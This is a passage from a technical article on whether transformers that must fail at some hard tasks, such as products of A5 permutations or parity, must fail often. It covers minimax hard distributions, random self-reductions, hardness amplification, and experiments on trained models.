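The restriction in a worst-case proof can be chosen freely, and often is. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier worst-case proof by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks, which also reduces the depth of threshold circuits by fixing bits at random. But its probabilities depend on the circuit, and the resulting strings look almost nothing like uniformly random ones. The errors it finds could all lie in a part of the input space that uniform sampling almost never reaches. Chen and colleagues may let the circuit determine which bits to fix, but they set those bits by fair coin tosses, so the errors they find are just as frequent under the uniform distribution.

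The task also has to stay hard under almost every restriction. Suppose the correct answer is the parity of a 10,000-bit string if its first 100 bits are all 0, and "even" otherwise. In the worst case, this task is about as hard for AC0 as parity, since a proof can begin by fixing the first 100 bits to 0. A random restriction almost never does this. A model that always answers "even" is wrong on only $2^{-101}$ of all strings, or about 4 in $10^{31}$.

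Parity stays hard under random restrictions as long as many free bits remain and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can become easy under a different distribution. Suppose each of 10,000 bits is 1 with probability 1 in 10,000, so that a string contains one 1 on average. An AC0 circuit can check whether a string has exactly 0, 1, 2 or 3 ones by examining every group of up to four positions. More than 98% of these strings have at most three ones, so the circuit can compute parity with more than 98% accuracy. On uniformly random strings, by Håstad's theorem, the accuracy of polynomial-size AC0 circuits is close to 50% once the strings are long enough. Peng and colleagues give a linguistic example of parity, deciding whether a phrase contains an even number of negations. Real phrases seldom contain more than two or three negations, while a uniformly random string corresponds to a text in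 which about half the words are negations.

The composition lemma depends on its distribution in the same way. It assumes that each of 1,000 people has one of 1,000 equally likely professions. If there were only 16 equally likely professions, the table would contain 4,000 bits, fewer than the 4,160 the layer can pass on, so the lemma would give no bound.

An average-case bound carries over to distributions close to the one it was proved for. If every small model is wrong with probability at least $\varepsilon$ under $D$, then under another distribution $D'$ it is wrong with probability at least $\varepsilon$ minus the total variation distance between $D$ and $D'$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. It is almost 1 for the uniform and the sparse strings above, so the bound for one implies nothing about the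 other. The inputs people give to a model are rarely close to uniform, so a claim about them needs its own proof or a measurement.

Most of these theorems cannot give an error rate for a deployed model, even on inputs from the right distribution, because $c_d$ and the constants in the wire bounds are unspecified. The composition lemma can give one, but only for a single attention layer.

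## If a model must fail somewhere, must it fail often?

Each average-case proof in the previous section needed its own argument, usually harder than the worst-case proof for the same task. For a given task and input distribution, a worst-case lower bound doesn't always imply an average-case one. But every task that is hard in the worst case is also hard on average under some distribution, at least for somewhat smaller models. A few tasks are hard on average even under the uniform distribution.

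### A hard task with almost no hard inputs

Take any function $f$ on strings of $n$ bits that has answers 0 and 1 and is hard in the worst case. Add 20 bits $y$ to the input and define

$$F(x, y) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if all 20 bits of } y \text{ are } 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the worst case, $F$ is as hard as $f$. Setting the 20 extra inputs of an exact circuit for $F$ to 0 gives an exact circuit for $f$ with no extra gates, so any lower bound on the size of exact circuits for $f$ also holds for $F$.

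$F$ is trivial on average. A model that always answers 0 can be wrong only when all 20 extra bits are 0, which has probability $2^{-20}$ under the uniform distribution, so its error rate is below one in a million. With 100 extra bits, it would be below one in $10^{30}$.

The parity task that was hard only when the first 100 bits were 0 is an example of this construction. The construction works for every $f$, so worst-case hardness does not in general imply average-case hardness under the uniform distribution.

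A balanced function can be as easy on average as $F$, which is almost always 0. If we change $F$ to equal the first bit of $x$ whenever $y$ is not all zeros, about half of its answers are 1, and a circuit that copies that bit is still wrong on fewer than one input in a million. When a function has far more answers of one kind than the other, small circuits can always do better than a coin toss, as Hirahara and Shimizu (2022) point out in *Hardness Self-Amplification from Feasible Hard-Core Sets*.

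The same thing can happen when only the distribution changes. He and colleagues take the word problem of $A_5$ and choose a distribution under which, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, at most three of the $n$ permutations are non-identity. A constant-depth threshold circuit can count the non-identity permutations up to each position. It uses these counts to locate them and looks up their product in a table. Its accuracy approaches 1 as $n$ grows, although no such family of circuits is right on every input if TC0 and NC1 differ.

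### One distribution that is hard for every small model

A model's worst-case error equals its highest average error over all input distributions, as explained in the first section. The distribution that gives this maximum may be different for each model, because it can put all its weight on one input that the model gets wrong. An average-case lower bound, however, needs a single distribution under which all small models err often.

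Such a distribution exists by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Here one player picks a circuit $C$ of size at most $s$, and the other picks an input $x$ of $n$ bits. The second player wins if $C(x) \neq f(x)$. Both players may choose at random. If $P$ stands for a probability distribution over circuits and $D$ for one over inputs, the theorem gives

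$$\min_{P}\,\max_{x}\,\Pr_{C \sim P}[C(x) \neq f(x)] \;=\; \max_{D}\,\min_{C}\,\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(x) \neq f(x)].$$

Now suppose no distribution is hard, so for every $D$ some circuit of size $s$ has error at most 1/3. The right side is then at most 1/3, and so is the left. We can therefore choose circuits of size $s$ at random so that, on every input, the chosen circuit is wrong with probability at most 1/3.

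Suppose we draw $k$ circuits in this way and take the majority of their outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability that at least half of the circuits are wrong on a given input is at most $e^{-k/18}$. The probability that the majority is wrong on at least one of the $2^n$ inputs is therefore at most $2^n e^{-k/18}$, which is below 1 once $k$ exceeds $18n\ln 2$, or about $12.5n$. So some choice of $k$ circuits has a correct majority on every input.

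So if $f$ has no exact circuit as small as this vote, there is a distribution over inputs under which every circuit of size $s$ is wrong more than a third of the time.

### What the vote costs

The vote adds one majority gate and one layer, and multiplies the size by about $12.5n$. To force a higher error rate, the same argument needs more circuits:

| Error rate forced on every small circuit | Circuits in the vote | At $n = 10{,}000$ |
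|---|---|---|
| 25% | $5.5n$ | 55,000 |
| 33% | $12.5n$ | 125,000 |
| 40% | $35n$ | 347,000 |
| 49% | $3{,}466n$ | 35 million |

This increase in size and depth doesn't matter for a task outside TC0, because a TC0 circuit stays in TC0 when its size is multiplied by a polynomial and it gains one more layer. But the increase is often too large for the lower bounds that theorists have proved. The best worst-case bounds for constant-depth threshold circuits are only just above $n$ wires, so dividing them by $12.5n$ gives a trivial bound.

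AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, but they can compute an approximate majority, which only has to be right when at least three quarters of its inputs agree. Suppose that for every input distribution, some AC0 circuit has an error of at most 1/8. Then about $22n$ AC0 circuits can be chosen so that, on every input, at least three quarters of them are right, and an approximate majority of their outputs is always correct. So the argument works for AC0 too, with a lower guaranteed error rate.

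We can apply the same sampling argument to the player who picks inputs. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* uses it to show that every task has "anti-checkers". These are small collections of inputs of the same length for which getting a certain fraction right takes almost as large a circuit as getting every input of that length right.

For a model with $B$ bits of parameters, about $50B$ inputs are enough for such a collection. Suppose that every setting of the parameters has an error rate above 1/3 under the hard distribution. If $50B$ inputs are drawn at random from that distribution, the probability that a given setting is wrong on fewer than a quarter of them is below $2^{-B}$. Summed over all $2^B$ settings, these probabilities come to less than 1, so there is some list of $50B$ inputs on which every setting is wrong at least a quarter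 of the time. For the model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, the list would contain 5.6 trillion inputs.

### Why nobody may ever meet the hard distribution

The minimax theorem proves that a hard distribution exists without describing it. For the padded function $F$, a hard distribution must give more than a third of its weight to strings whose 20 extra bits are all 0, since otherwise a model that always answers 0 would err at most a third of the time. If users almost never supply such strings, the bound doesn't apply to the error rate they see.

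*Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games* shows that small circuits can generate a hard distribution. Such a circuit stores an anti-checker, which is a collection of inputs, and picks one of them at random. But someone has to find that collection first, and the proof that it exists doesn't show how.

Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey describes an even more extreme case, Leonid Levin's result that a single artificial distribution makes average-case and worst-case difficulty coincide for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Li and Vitányi later proved this using a distribution in which a string's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that prints it. If an algorithm makes mistakes at length $n$, then "the first string of length $n$ that this algorithm gets wrong" is a short description of a bad input, so that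 input has a large weight. No program can compute these weights. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention the argument that an efficient program should be able to draw samples from any distribution found in nature, which is not possible for this one.

### Turning any sequence into a random one

Some tasks are hard on uniformly random inputs whenever they are hard in the worst case, because they have a random self-reduction. This is a way to compute the answer on any chosen input from the answers on randomly distributed inputs.

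The word problem of $A_5$ has an especially simple one. There are 60 even permutations of five objects. The input is a sequence $g_1, \dots, g_n$ of them, and the answer is the product $y = g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n$. Draw $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$ independently and uniformly from the same 60 permutations, and replace each $g_i$ by

$$\tilde g_i = h_{i-1}^{-1}\, g_i\, h_i.$$

In the version with five people and their hats, this amounts to putting a random rearrangement and its reversal between every two moves, then merging them with the moves on either side. When we multiply the new sequence together, the $h_i$ at the end of one factor meets its inverse at the start of the next, and the two cancel. Only the inverse of $h_0$ at the front and $h_n$ at the back are left over, so the new product is

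$$\tilde y = h_0^{-1}\, y\, h_n.$$

Anyone who knows $\tilde y$ can therefore recover the original answer as $y = h_0\, \tilde y\, h_n^{-1}$.

The new sequence is uniformly random whatever the old one was. For a fixed $h_0$, each target sequence comes from exactly one choice of $h_1, \dots, h_n$, namely $h_i = g_i^{-1} h_{i-1} \tilde g_i$, computed from left to right. All $60^n$ sequences are therefore equally likely.

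Addition on a clock with 60 positions works the same way. To add 7, 20 and 40, we draw four random numbers, say 13, 50, 2 and 31. The new sequence is $7 - 13 + 50 = 44$, then $20 - 50 + 2 = -28$, which is 32 on this clock, then $40 - 2 + 31 = 69$, which is 9. These add up to 25 on the clock, and $13 + 25 - 31 = 7$, which is also the sum of 7, 20 and 40 on the clock.

Now suppose that a circuit names the right product on at least two thirds of uniformly random sequences. On any particular sequence, however unusual, it is right with probability at least 2/3 after this randomisation. A vote over about $74n$ independent randomisations is then wrong with probability below $60^{-n}$, so some fixed choice of the random permutations makes the vote right on all $60^n$ sequences. The extra steps before and after each run are table lookups, so the depth stays constant. If no constant-depth threshold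 circuit of polynomial size is exact, every such circuit must be wrong on more than a third of uniformly random sequences. (A later section uses the same trick to repair a model instead of to prove that it fails.)

Parity is also a word problem, for a group with two elements, and it has the same kind of random self-reduction. The 401-gate circuit computes the parity of 10,000 bits with an error of 3 in 100,000, while an exact circuit of its kind needs about 10,000 gates. The self-reduction doesn't rule this out, because making the small circuit exact by voting would take, by the same calculation, about 1,500 copies, or some 600,000 gates, and an extra layer. A self-reduction turns a worst-case bound into an average-case bound only for circuits many times smaller than the worst-case bound.

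### From slightly better than guessing to always right

A random guess at the product is right one time in 60. If TC0 and NC1 differ, constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can hardly do better on uniformly random sequences. This result goes back to *Shielding circuits with groups* (2014). In that paper, Miles and Viola wanted to protect cryptographic hardware from an attacker who can observe something about the values on its wires. They credit the self-reduction to Joe Kilian's 1988 work.

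Assuming that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size cannot solve every problem in NC1, Miles and Viola prove that, for every constant $k$ and infinitely many lengths $t$, no such circuit of size $t^k$ can distinguish a uniformly random sequence from a random sequence with a prescribed product, except with an advantage below $t^{-k}$. Their proof starts from a circuit that can distinguish sequences with product $\alpha$ from sequences whose product is the identity. Barrington's construction turns any yes-or-no question in NC1 into a sequence whose product is $\alpha$ if the answer is yes and the identity if it is no. The proof randomises that sequence many times and counts how often the circuit's output indicates $\alpha$. Threshold circuits can do this counting, so they could solve every problem in NC1, which contradicts the assumption.

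He and colleagues derive a bound on accuracy from this theorem, and also give a direct proof. Suppose a circuit $C$ outputs the correct product of a uniformly random sequence with probability $1/60 + \delta$. A simple vote over many randomisations may now fail, because a wrong answer can be more common than the right one. For example, a circuit could be right 5% of the time, three times the guessing rate, and spread the other 95% evenly over 12 wrong answers, each of which would get about 8% of the votes.

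The direct proof looks at the whole pattern of votes:

1. Each run produces an estimate of $y$. Write the circuit's answer on the randomised sequence as $e\,\tilde y$, where $e$ is the identity if the answer is right. The estimate is then $(h_0\, e\, h_0^{-1})\, y$. Because the randomised sequence carries no information about $h_0$, the factor in brackets has the same distribution for every original sequence. Call its 60 probabilities the circuit's error profile.
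2. After many runs, the frequencies of the 60 possible estimates are close to the error profile, shifted by the unknown answer $y$.
3. The new circuit has the error profile stored in it. It compares the observed frequencies with all 60 shifts of the profile and outputs the one that fits best.

The procedure could fail only if two different shifts fitted equally well. The error profile would then stay the same when every element is multiplied by some permutation $u$ other than the identity. Because $h_0$ is random, the profile gives equal probability to $g$ and $hgh^{-1}$ for every $h$, so it would also stay the same under multiplication by every permutation of the form $huh^{-1}$. For any such $u$, these permutations generate all of $A_5$, so every probability would equal 1/60. This contradicts the fact that the probability of no error is $1/60 + \delta$.

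The number of runs is proportional to $n/\delta^2$, which is polynomial as long as $\delta$ is at least $n^{-k}$ for some constant $k$. The result is then an exact constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size. But the constant is very large. For 100 permutations and an accuracy of $1/60 + 1/100$, the proof requires about 31 trillion runs, while an accuracy of two thirds requires only about 7,400.

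In its usual form, the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ rules out exact circuits only at infinitely many lengths, so the accuracy bound also holds at infinitely many lengths. In an unreviewed preprint, He and colleagues assume the slightly stronger statement that every family of such circuits fails at all sufficiently large lengths, so their bound holds at all those lengths too. The theorem of Miles and Viola, first published in 2013, doesn't depend on the preprint.

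### Why the group matters

The randomisation works in every group, but it can only spread hardness that already exists, and in many groups the word problem is easy. A group is solvable if we can build it in stages from commutative groups, in which the order of multiplication does not matter. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply long sequences in every solvable group, so no worst-case bound against these circuits is possible there. For every finite group that is not solvable, the word problem is complete for NC1.

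A threshold circuit can do better than blind guessing on some nonsolvable groups. The group $S_5$, for example, contains all 120 permutations of five objects, half of them even and half odd. A product is odd exactly when an odd number of its factors are odd, so a threshold circuit can compute its parity by counting the odd factors. That leaves 60 candidates, and a random guess among them is right one time in 60, twice the rate of a blind guess. The last step of the proof above fails for $S_5$ because the permutations $huh^{-1}$ for an even $u$ generate only the even half of the group.

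$A_5$ has no such shortcut. Miles and Viola use the fact that every element of $A_5$ has the form $\beta\gamma\beta^{-1}\gamma^{-1}$. In a commutative group, this expression is always the identity. Summarising elements of $A_5$ by elements of a commutative group therefore gives all 60 the same summary, so counting gives no information about the product.

He and colleagues use these groups to illustrate three "degrees of seriality", which grade how hard a task is for a single pass of a transformer. A task is "inherently serial" if it is hard in the worst case and "average-case serial" if it is hard on average. It is "maximally serial", the highest grade, if every constant-depth circuit family of polynomial size beats the guessing rate by less than $n^{-k}$, for every constant $k$, once inputs are long enough.

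| Word problem | Guessing rate | Best accuracy in TC0 for long inputs | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with 60 positions, uniform inputs | 1/60 | 1 | none |
| $A_5$, at most three permutations that move anything, with rare exceptions | depends on the distribution | approaches 1 | inherently serial |
| $S_5$, uniform inputs | 1/120 | 1/60 | average-case serial |
| $A_5$, uniform inputs | 1/60 | 1/60 | maximally serial |

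All the entries except the first row assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. (The next section reports how trained transformers do on these tasks.)

### Permanents and triangles

Random self-reductions also exist for some tasks that don't involve groups, such as computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to plus, so for two rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ it is $ad + bc$. No known algorithm computes it efficiently for large matrices. In 1991 Richard Lipton showed that computing it for almost all matrices is as hard as computing it for every matrix, when the entries are numbers modulo a prime $p$ larger than $n + 1$.

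One can find the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix $A$ by choosing a uniformly random matrix $R$ and asking for the permanents of $A + R$, $A + 2R$, and so on up to $A + (n+1)R$. Each of these matrices is uniformly random on its own. The permanent of $A + tR$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, so its values at these $n + 1$ points determine its value at $t = 0$, which is the permanent of $A$.

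For instance, take $p = 7$, let $A$ have rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, and let $R$ have rows $(2, 5)$ and $(1, 3)$. The permanents of $A + R$, $A + 2R$ and $A + 3R$ are 0, 5 and 4 modulo 7. The permanent of $A + tR$ is a polynomial $q(t)$ of degree at most 2, so $q(0) = 3q(1) - 3q(2) + q(3)$. This gives $3 \cdot 0 - 3 \cdot 5 + 4 = -11$, which is 3 modulo 7. Computing the permanent of $A$ directly gives $1 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 3 = 10$, which is also 3 modulo 7.

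All $n + 1$ answers must be right. A model that errs on at most one random matrix in $3(n+1)$ gets all of them right with probability at least 2/3, so for $100 \times 100$ matrices the error rate must be below about 1 in 300. In this simple form, the result implies that small models are wrong on a small but noticeable share of matrices, much smaller than the near-total failure for $A_5$. The same idea works for any low-degree polynomial. Kabanets (2003), in *Derandomization*, credits it to Beaver and Feigenbaum and to Lipton.

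Hirahara and Shimizu prove a much stronger result for a different natural task. The input is a graph with three groups of $n$ points each, where each link between points in different groups is present with probability one half. The task is to decide whether the number of triangles is odd. If a circuit of size $s$ is right on more than half of these graphs by any fixed margin, however small, then a randomised circuit of size proportional to $n^2 + s$ is right with probability at least 2/3 on every graph.

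### Making a new task that is harder

When a task has no self-reduction, theorists can often build a related task that is hard on average, a technique called hardness amplification. The best-known example is Andrew Yao's XOR lemma. It applies to a function $f$ that small circuits get wrong on a small share $\delta$ of inputs. If $k$ is large enough, somewhat smaller circuits do little better than a coin toss at computing the parity of $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_k)$ on $k$ independent inputs.

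The rate is what one would expect if a model answered each of the $k$ questions separately and made independent errors. The parity of its answers would then be right with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 (1 - 2\delta)^k.$$

For $\delta = 1\%$ and $k = 500$, this is 50.002%. The hard part of the proof is showing that no small circuit gains much by looking at all $k$ inputs together.

One proof uses a 1995 theorem of Russell Impagliazzo. If every circuit of size $s$ is wrong on a share $\delta$ of inputs, then there is a fixed set containing a share of order $\delta$ of the inputs on which every somewhat smaller circuit does barely better than guessing, even though different circuits can make different mistakes. If $\delta = 1\%$, several of 500 random inputs will probably fall into that set, and one nearly unpredictable answer is enough to make the parity of all 500 answers nearly unpredictable.

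The XOR lemma needs a function that is already somewhat hard on average. To start from worst-case hardness alone, theorists use error-correcting codes, as Kabanets explains. They write all $2^n$ answers of $f$ as one long string and encode it so that a decoder can recover the original from a damaged copy of the encoding. The encoded string is the list of answers of a new function $g$. If a small circuit is right about $g$ on noticeably more than half of inputs, its answers form a damaged copy, and a decoder that works out one answer at a time turns the circuit into a small exact circuit for $f$. With so much damage, several originals may fit, so the decoder produces a short list of candidates that includes the right one.

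This proves that $g$ is hard on average, but not that $f$ is. For example, the padded function $F$ can be encoded this way, yet a model that always answers 0 is still right about $F$ on almost every input. Results of this kind therefore mostly concern whole classes of tasks. *Majority vs. Approximate Linear Sum and Average-Case Complexity Below NC1* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows for certain weak circuit classes that if some task solvable in exponential time is hard on average under some distribution, then some such task is hard on average under the uniform distribution.

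Self-reductions have also helped prove average-case bounds without unproved assumptions. Lijie Chen uses Barrington's theorem and an NC1-complete task with a random self-reduction to strengthen a worst-case lower bound by Murray and Williams. The bound applies to ACC0 circuits, which are AC0 circuits with added gates that count modulo a fixed number. For every constant $c$, some task in a class slightly larger than NP has no polynomial-size ACC0 circuits that are right on more than a fraction $1/2 + 1/\log^c n$ of inputs. The class containing this task is far larger than NC1, so the theorem does not settle how hard $A_5$ products are.

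### Where these methods stop

A link between worst case and average case would be most useful for NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. Every problem in NP can be translated into any of them. Bogdanov and Trevisan show in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* that the usual kind of reduction almost certainly cannot provide this link.

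Their result builds on an argument by Feigenbaum and Fortnow. Suppose that a procedure could decide whether any given formula has a solution by asking questions about random instances of some NP problem, all chosen before it sees any answer. Someone could then use it to prove to a sceptic that a formula has no solution:

1. The sceptic runs the procedure many times and hands over all the questions.
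2. The prover answers them, and must supply a checkable proof for every "yes".
3. The sceptic knows what share of random instances have the answer "yes", and rejects if there are noticeably fewer than that.

A dishonest prover can only turn a "yes" into a "no", and only a few times before the count looks wrong. At least one run therefore gets only correct answers. So there would be short, checkable proofs that formulas have no solution, and the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that theorists believe to be distinct, would collapse. Feigenbaum and Fortnow had to assume that every question follows the same fixed distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan remove that condition, so their result covers any such procedure, provided it works with every solver that is right on most inputs.

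The self-reductions for $A_5$ and the permanent also choose all their questions in advance, but they don't contradict the theorem because neither task is known to be NP-complete. The theorem doesn't rule out procedures that choose later questions based on earlier answers, or procedures that examine the solver's code rather than only its answers. Miklós Ajtai found a reduction that uses earlier answers in this way for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It connects the average case of one problem to the worst case of another, but the second is probably not NP-complete. NP-complete problems may still be hard on average, but these methods would not turn a proof that a small model must fail on some formulas into a proof that it fails on many.

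Shaltiel and Viola, in *Hardness Amplification Proofs Require Majority*, show that the standard proofs of strong hardness amplification work only for circuit classes that can compute majority. The proofs therefore don't apply to weak classes such as AC0, which cannot compute it. TC0 can compute majority, but theorists have no strong worst-case bounds for TC0 to amplify.

Finally, every known proof of hardness amplification covers smaller circuits than the hardness assumption it starts from. If $f$ is hard for circuits of size $s$, and the new task is meant to hold circuits to an advantage of $\varepsilon$ over guessing, the proof covers only circuits of size at most $\varepsilon s$. For yes/no tasks, the best known results cover only $\varepsilon^2 s$. *Lower bounds on the query complexity of non-uniform and adaptive reductions* (Artemenko and Shaltiel, 2012) proves that losing a factor of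 order $\varepsilon$ in size is unavoidable for essentially all known types of proof.

In the simplest case, a model answers a share $\varepsilon$ of questions correctly and leaves the rest blank. A procedure that asks it far fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ questions will probably get only blanks, so it cannot use the model to compute $f$. Artemenko and Shaltiel show that the procedure must ask at least $1/(100\varepsilon)$ questions, even if it also receives a limited amount of advice about that particular model and can choose each question after seeing the previous answers.

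Suppose someone had proved that a yes/no task needs a billion gates in the worst case, and wanted a related yes/no task on which small circuits are right at most 50.1% of the time. Ignoring constant factors, known methods would prove that limit only for circuits of up to 1,000 gates, and no proof of the usual type could extend it beyond about a million gates.

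## Do trained models do as well as their size allows?

Every lower bound so far covers all settings of a model's parameters at once. Training arrives at one setting, which may be far from the best. If $M_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat\theta$ is the setting that training finds, then

$$\mathrm{err}_D(M_{\hat\theta}) \;\geq\; \min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{err}_D(M_\theta).$$

Lower bounds limit how accurate any model of a given size can be, while experiments measure how accurate trained models are. A trained model with a low error shows that a model of its size can do the task. A high error is less informative, because it could mean either that no parameter setting does better or that training failed to find one that does. Experiments on tasks where the best possible accuracy for that size is known help to distinguish these explanations.

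### Products of permutations, with a chain and without

In their 2026 preprint, He and colleagues trained small transformers on the word problems of four groups. The models had 2, 4 or 8 layers and a width of 512, and each group element was one token. For sequences of up to 32 elements, training used about 1.5 million random examples. The models could not have memorised the answers, because there are $60^8$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{14}$, sequences of eight elements of $A_5$. Each test used 10,000 new sequences.

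Some models learned to write out the running products $g_1$, $g_1g_2$, $g_1g_2g_3$ and so on as a chain before answering. Others had to answer in a single pass, but their training also supplied the correct running product as a target at every position. The table gives approximate accuracies for 4-layer models on sequences of 128 elements. The ceilings for $S_5$ and $A_5$ assume that TC0 and NC1 differ.

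| Group | Ceiling for long inputs | Trained with a chain | Same models, chain erased | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with 60 positions | 1 | 1 | 1/60 | 1 |
| $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ | 1 | 1 | 1/60 | 1/4 |
| $S_5$ | 1/60 | 1 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| $A_5$ | 1/60 | 1 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

On $A_5$, the models that wrote a chain had an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. He and colleagues then replaced each finished chain with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template. Accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, compared with 0.0167 for blind guessing. With 10,000 test sequences, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.0013, so these models did no better than chance.

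He and colleagues conclude that the accuracy exactly meets the ceiling their theorem predicts. However, erasing the chain does just as much damage on the clock and on $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, where the ceiling is 1, and on parity, where accuracy falls from 1.000 to about 0.50. During training, the model could always read its answer off a chain, so it didn't need to learn another method, and no training example contained a chain of filler. The drop on $A_5$ would probably occur whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ, so it is weak evidence for the ceiling.

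### How far a single pass gets

The models trained without a chain provide a better test. On $A_5$, accuracy collapsed at 16 elements with 2 layers and at 64 elements with 4 layers, but was still 0.886 at 64 elements with 8 layers. He and colleagues measured how far into a sequence the running product stayed at least 90% accurate. That distance was about 8 elements with 2 layers, 30 with 4 and 110 with 8. For the two shallower models, it hardly depended on the sequence's total length.

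One way to multiply a long sequence is to merge neighbouring products in pairs. With one round of merging per layer, $L$ layers can handle $2^L$ elements, so models with 2, 4 and 8 layers can handle 4, 16 and 256. The trained models did better than this at 2 and 4 layers but worse at 8, where the limit probably came from training rather than depth.

These results agree with the theorem that $A_5$ is hard on average, but they do not prove it. The theorem assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, and no experiment on sequences of 128 elements can test that assumption. The theorem also applies only beyond some unknown length, which may grow with the model's depth and size. An accuracy of 0.886 is 53 times the guessing rate, so the ceiling of 1/60 does not yet hold for 8 layers at 64 elements. The collapse at greater lengths is what we would expect from the theorem, but stalled training would produce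 the same pattern.

Another of their experiments shows such a training failure directly. He and colleagues trained 4-layer models to write only every $k$-th running product, so each step of the chain had to multiply in $k$ new elements. For every $k$ above 1, accuracy stayed at the guessing rate. Yet 4-layer models without a chain could multiply about 30 elements in one pass, so multiplying in two new elements per step, as $k = 2$ requires, should have been well within their capacity.

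### A perfect circuit that training does not find

The gap between what is possible and what trained models achieve is clearest on $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$. Each element of this group pairs an even permutation of four objects with a position on a five-hour clock. There are 12 such permutations, so the group has 60 elements, the same number as $A_5$. $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ is solvable, so a constant-depth threshold circuit can multiply any sequence of its elements exactly.

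Such a circuit can count in two rounds. Four of the 12 permutations commute with one another: the identity and the three double swaps, which swap the objects in two pairs. Each of the 12 is one of these four combined with zero, one or two turns of a fixed three-object rotation. The circuit first counts the turns before each position. It then uses a table to move all the turns to the end of the sequence, which may change one double swap into another. The remaining double swaps commute, so a second round of counting gives their product. The clock positions only need to be added up.

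The trained models learned only the first round. They predicted the number of turns and the clock position with at least 99.9% accuracy, and together these narrow the answer to four candidates. Their accuracy on the full product was between 24.9% and 25.1%, about what guessing among those four would give.

A ceiling of 1 means that some constant depth is enough, but that depth may be more than four layers, so in principle the models may have been too small. Their size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The 25% is an average over all positions from the 16th onwards. If these models had multiplied about 30 elements correctly, as the 4-layer models did on $A_5$, their average on sequences of 64 would have been well above 40%. They therefore did worse at these positions than the models trained on $A_5$, even though their group is easier in theory.

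What a model learns also depends on what it is trained to predict. When the final answer was the only target, models stayed within 0.0012 of the guessing rate on all four groups at every length, even on sequences of eight clock positions, which models trained on running products could add up. For parity, training on the answer alone gave 66% accuracy at 8 bits and 50% at greater lengths. With running parities as targets, 15 of 18 training runs reached at least 99.7%, and the other three stayed at 50%. Size cannot explain the failures, because other runs with the same design succeeded.

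### The same products in words

He and colleagues also tested Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models, on the same products described in words. An object can have 60 orientations. The prompt gives the starting orientation, a list of rotations, and where each rotation leads from every orientation. The model has to name the final orientation after at most 2,048 tokens of chain of thought. The table shows the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested, on 200 problems of each kind.

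| Group | 4 rotations | 6 | 8 | 16 | Chain replaced by filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_5$ | 62% | 37% | 29% | 4% | 1–2% |
| Clock with 60 positions | 60% | 32% | 14% | 1% | 1–2% |
| $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ | 65% | 45% | 24% | 4% | 1–3% |

Without the content of its chain, the model did no better than chance even with four rotations. A limit that applies only to long inputs cannot explain this, because much smaller transformers trained for the task tracked longer products in a single pass. He and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy on longer problems to the need for serial computation. But accuracy fell just as steeply on the clock task, where counting is enough, and the cap of 2,048 tokens may also have contributed.

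The researchers report that they expected filler to hardly hurt performance on the two solvable groups, but they were wrong. The models worked through all three kinds of product step by step and did not use the shortcuts that solvable groups allow. The theorem sets an upper limit on accuracy, so it doesn't predict how far below that limit a model will fall.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Many trained transformers also fail at parity, even though some setting of their weights can compute it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes this to how strongly the answer depends on single input bits. The average sensitivity $as_n(f)$ of a yes/no function is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of $n$ bits. For parity it is $n$, because every flip changes the answer. For majority it is of order $\sqrt n$, or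 about 80 at 10,001 bits, because a flip matters only when the number of 1s is as close as possible to half the bits. For a function that returns the first bit, it is 1.

Flipping one bit of a long input of $n$ bits usually changes an internal value by only about $1/n$, so a model that computes parity has to magnify this difference. Layer normalisation can do this. It takes the list of numbers for a token, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the numbers are nearly equal, their standard deviation is very small, so dividing by it magnifies any difference between them.

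Hahn and Rofin prove a lower bound on the magnification that a function requires:

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2\big] \;\geq\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Blowup}(x)$ is an upper limit on the total magnification for input $x$, $H$ is the number of attention heads, and $C$ depends on the size of the parameters. The right side grows roughly like $\sqrt n$ for parity, so longer inputs require larger parameters or more magnification, but it does not grow for majority or the first-bit function.

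High magnification makes a model fragile. A small random change to the parameters usually makes the nearly equal numbers less equal, and most of the magnification disappears. To measure the effect, Hahn and Rofin add a random vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ to the parameters of a transformer $T_\theta$ and take the average squared change in its output. For a transformer with outputs $1$ and $-1$, $L$ layers and width $d > 12L$, they prove that

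$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\Delta}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x))^2\big] \;\geq\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n(T_\theta)}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

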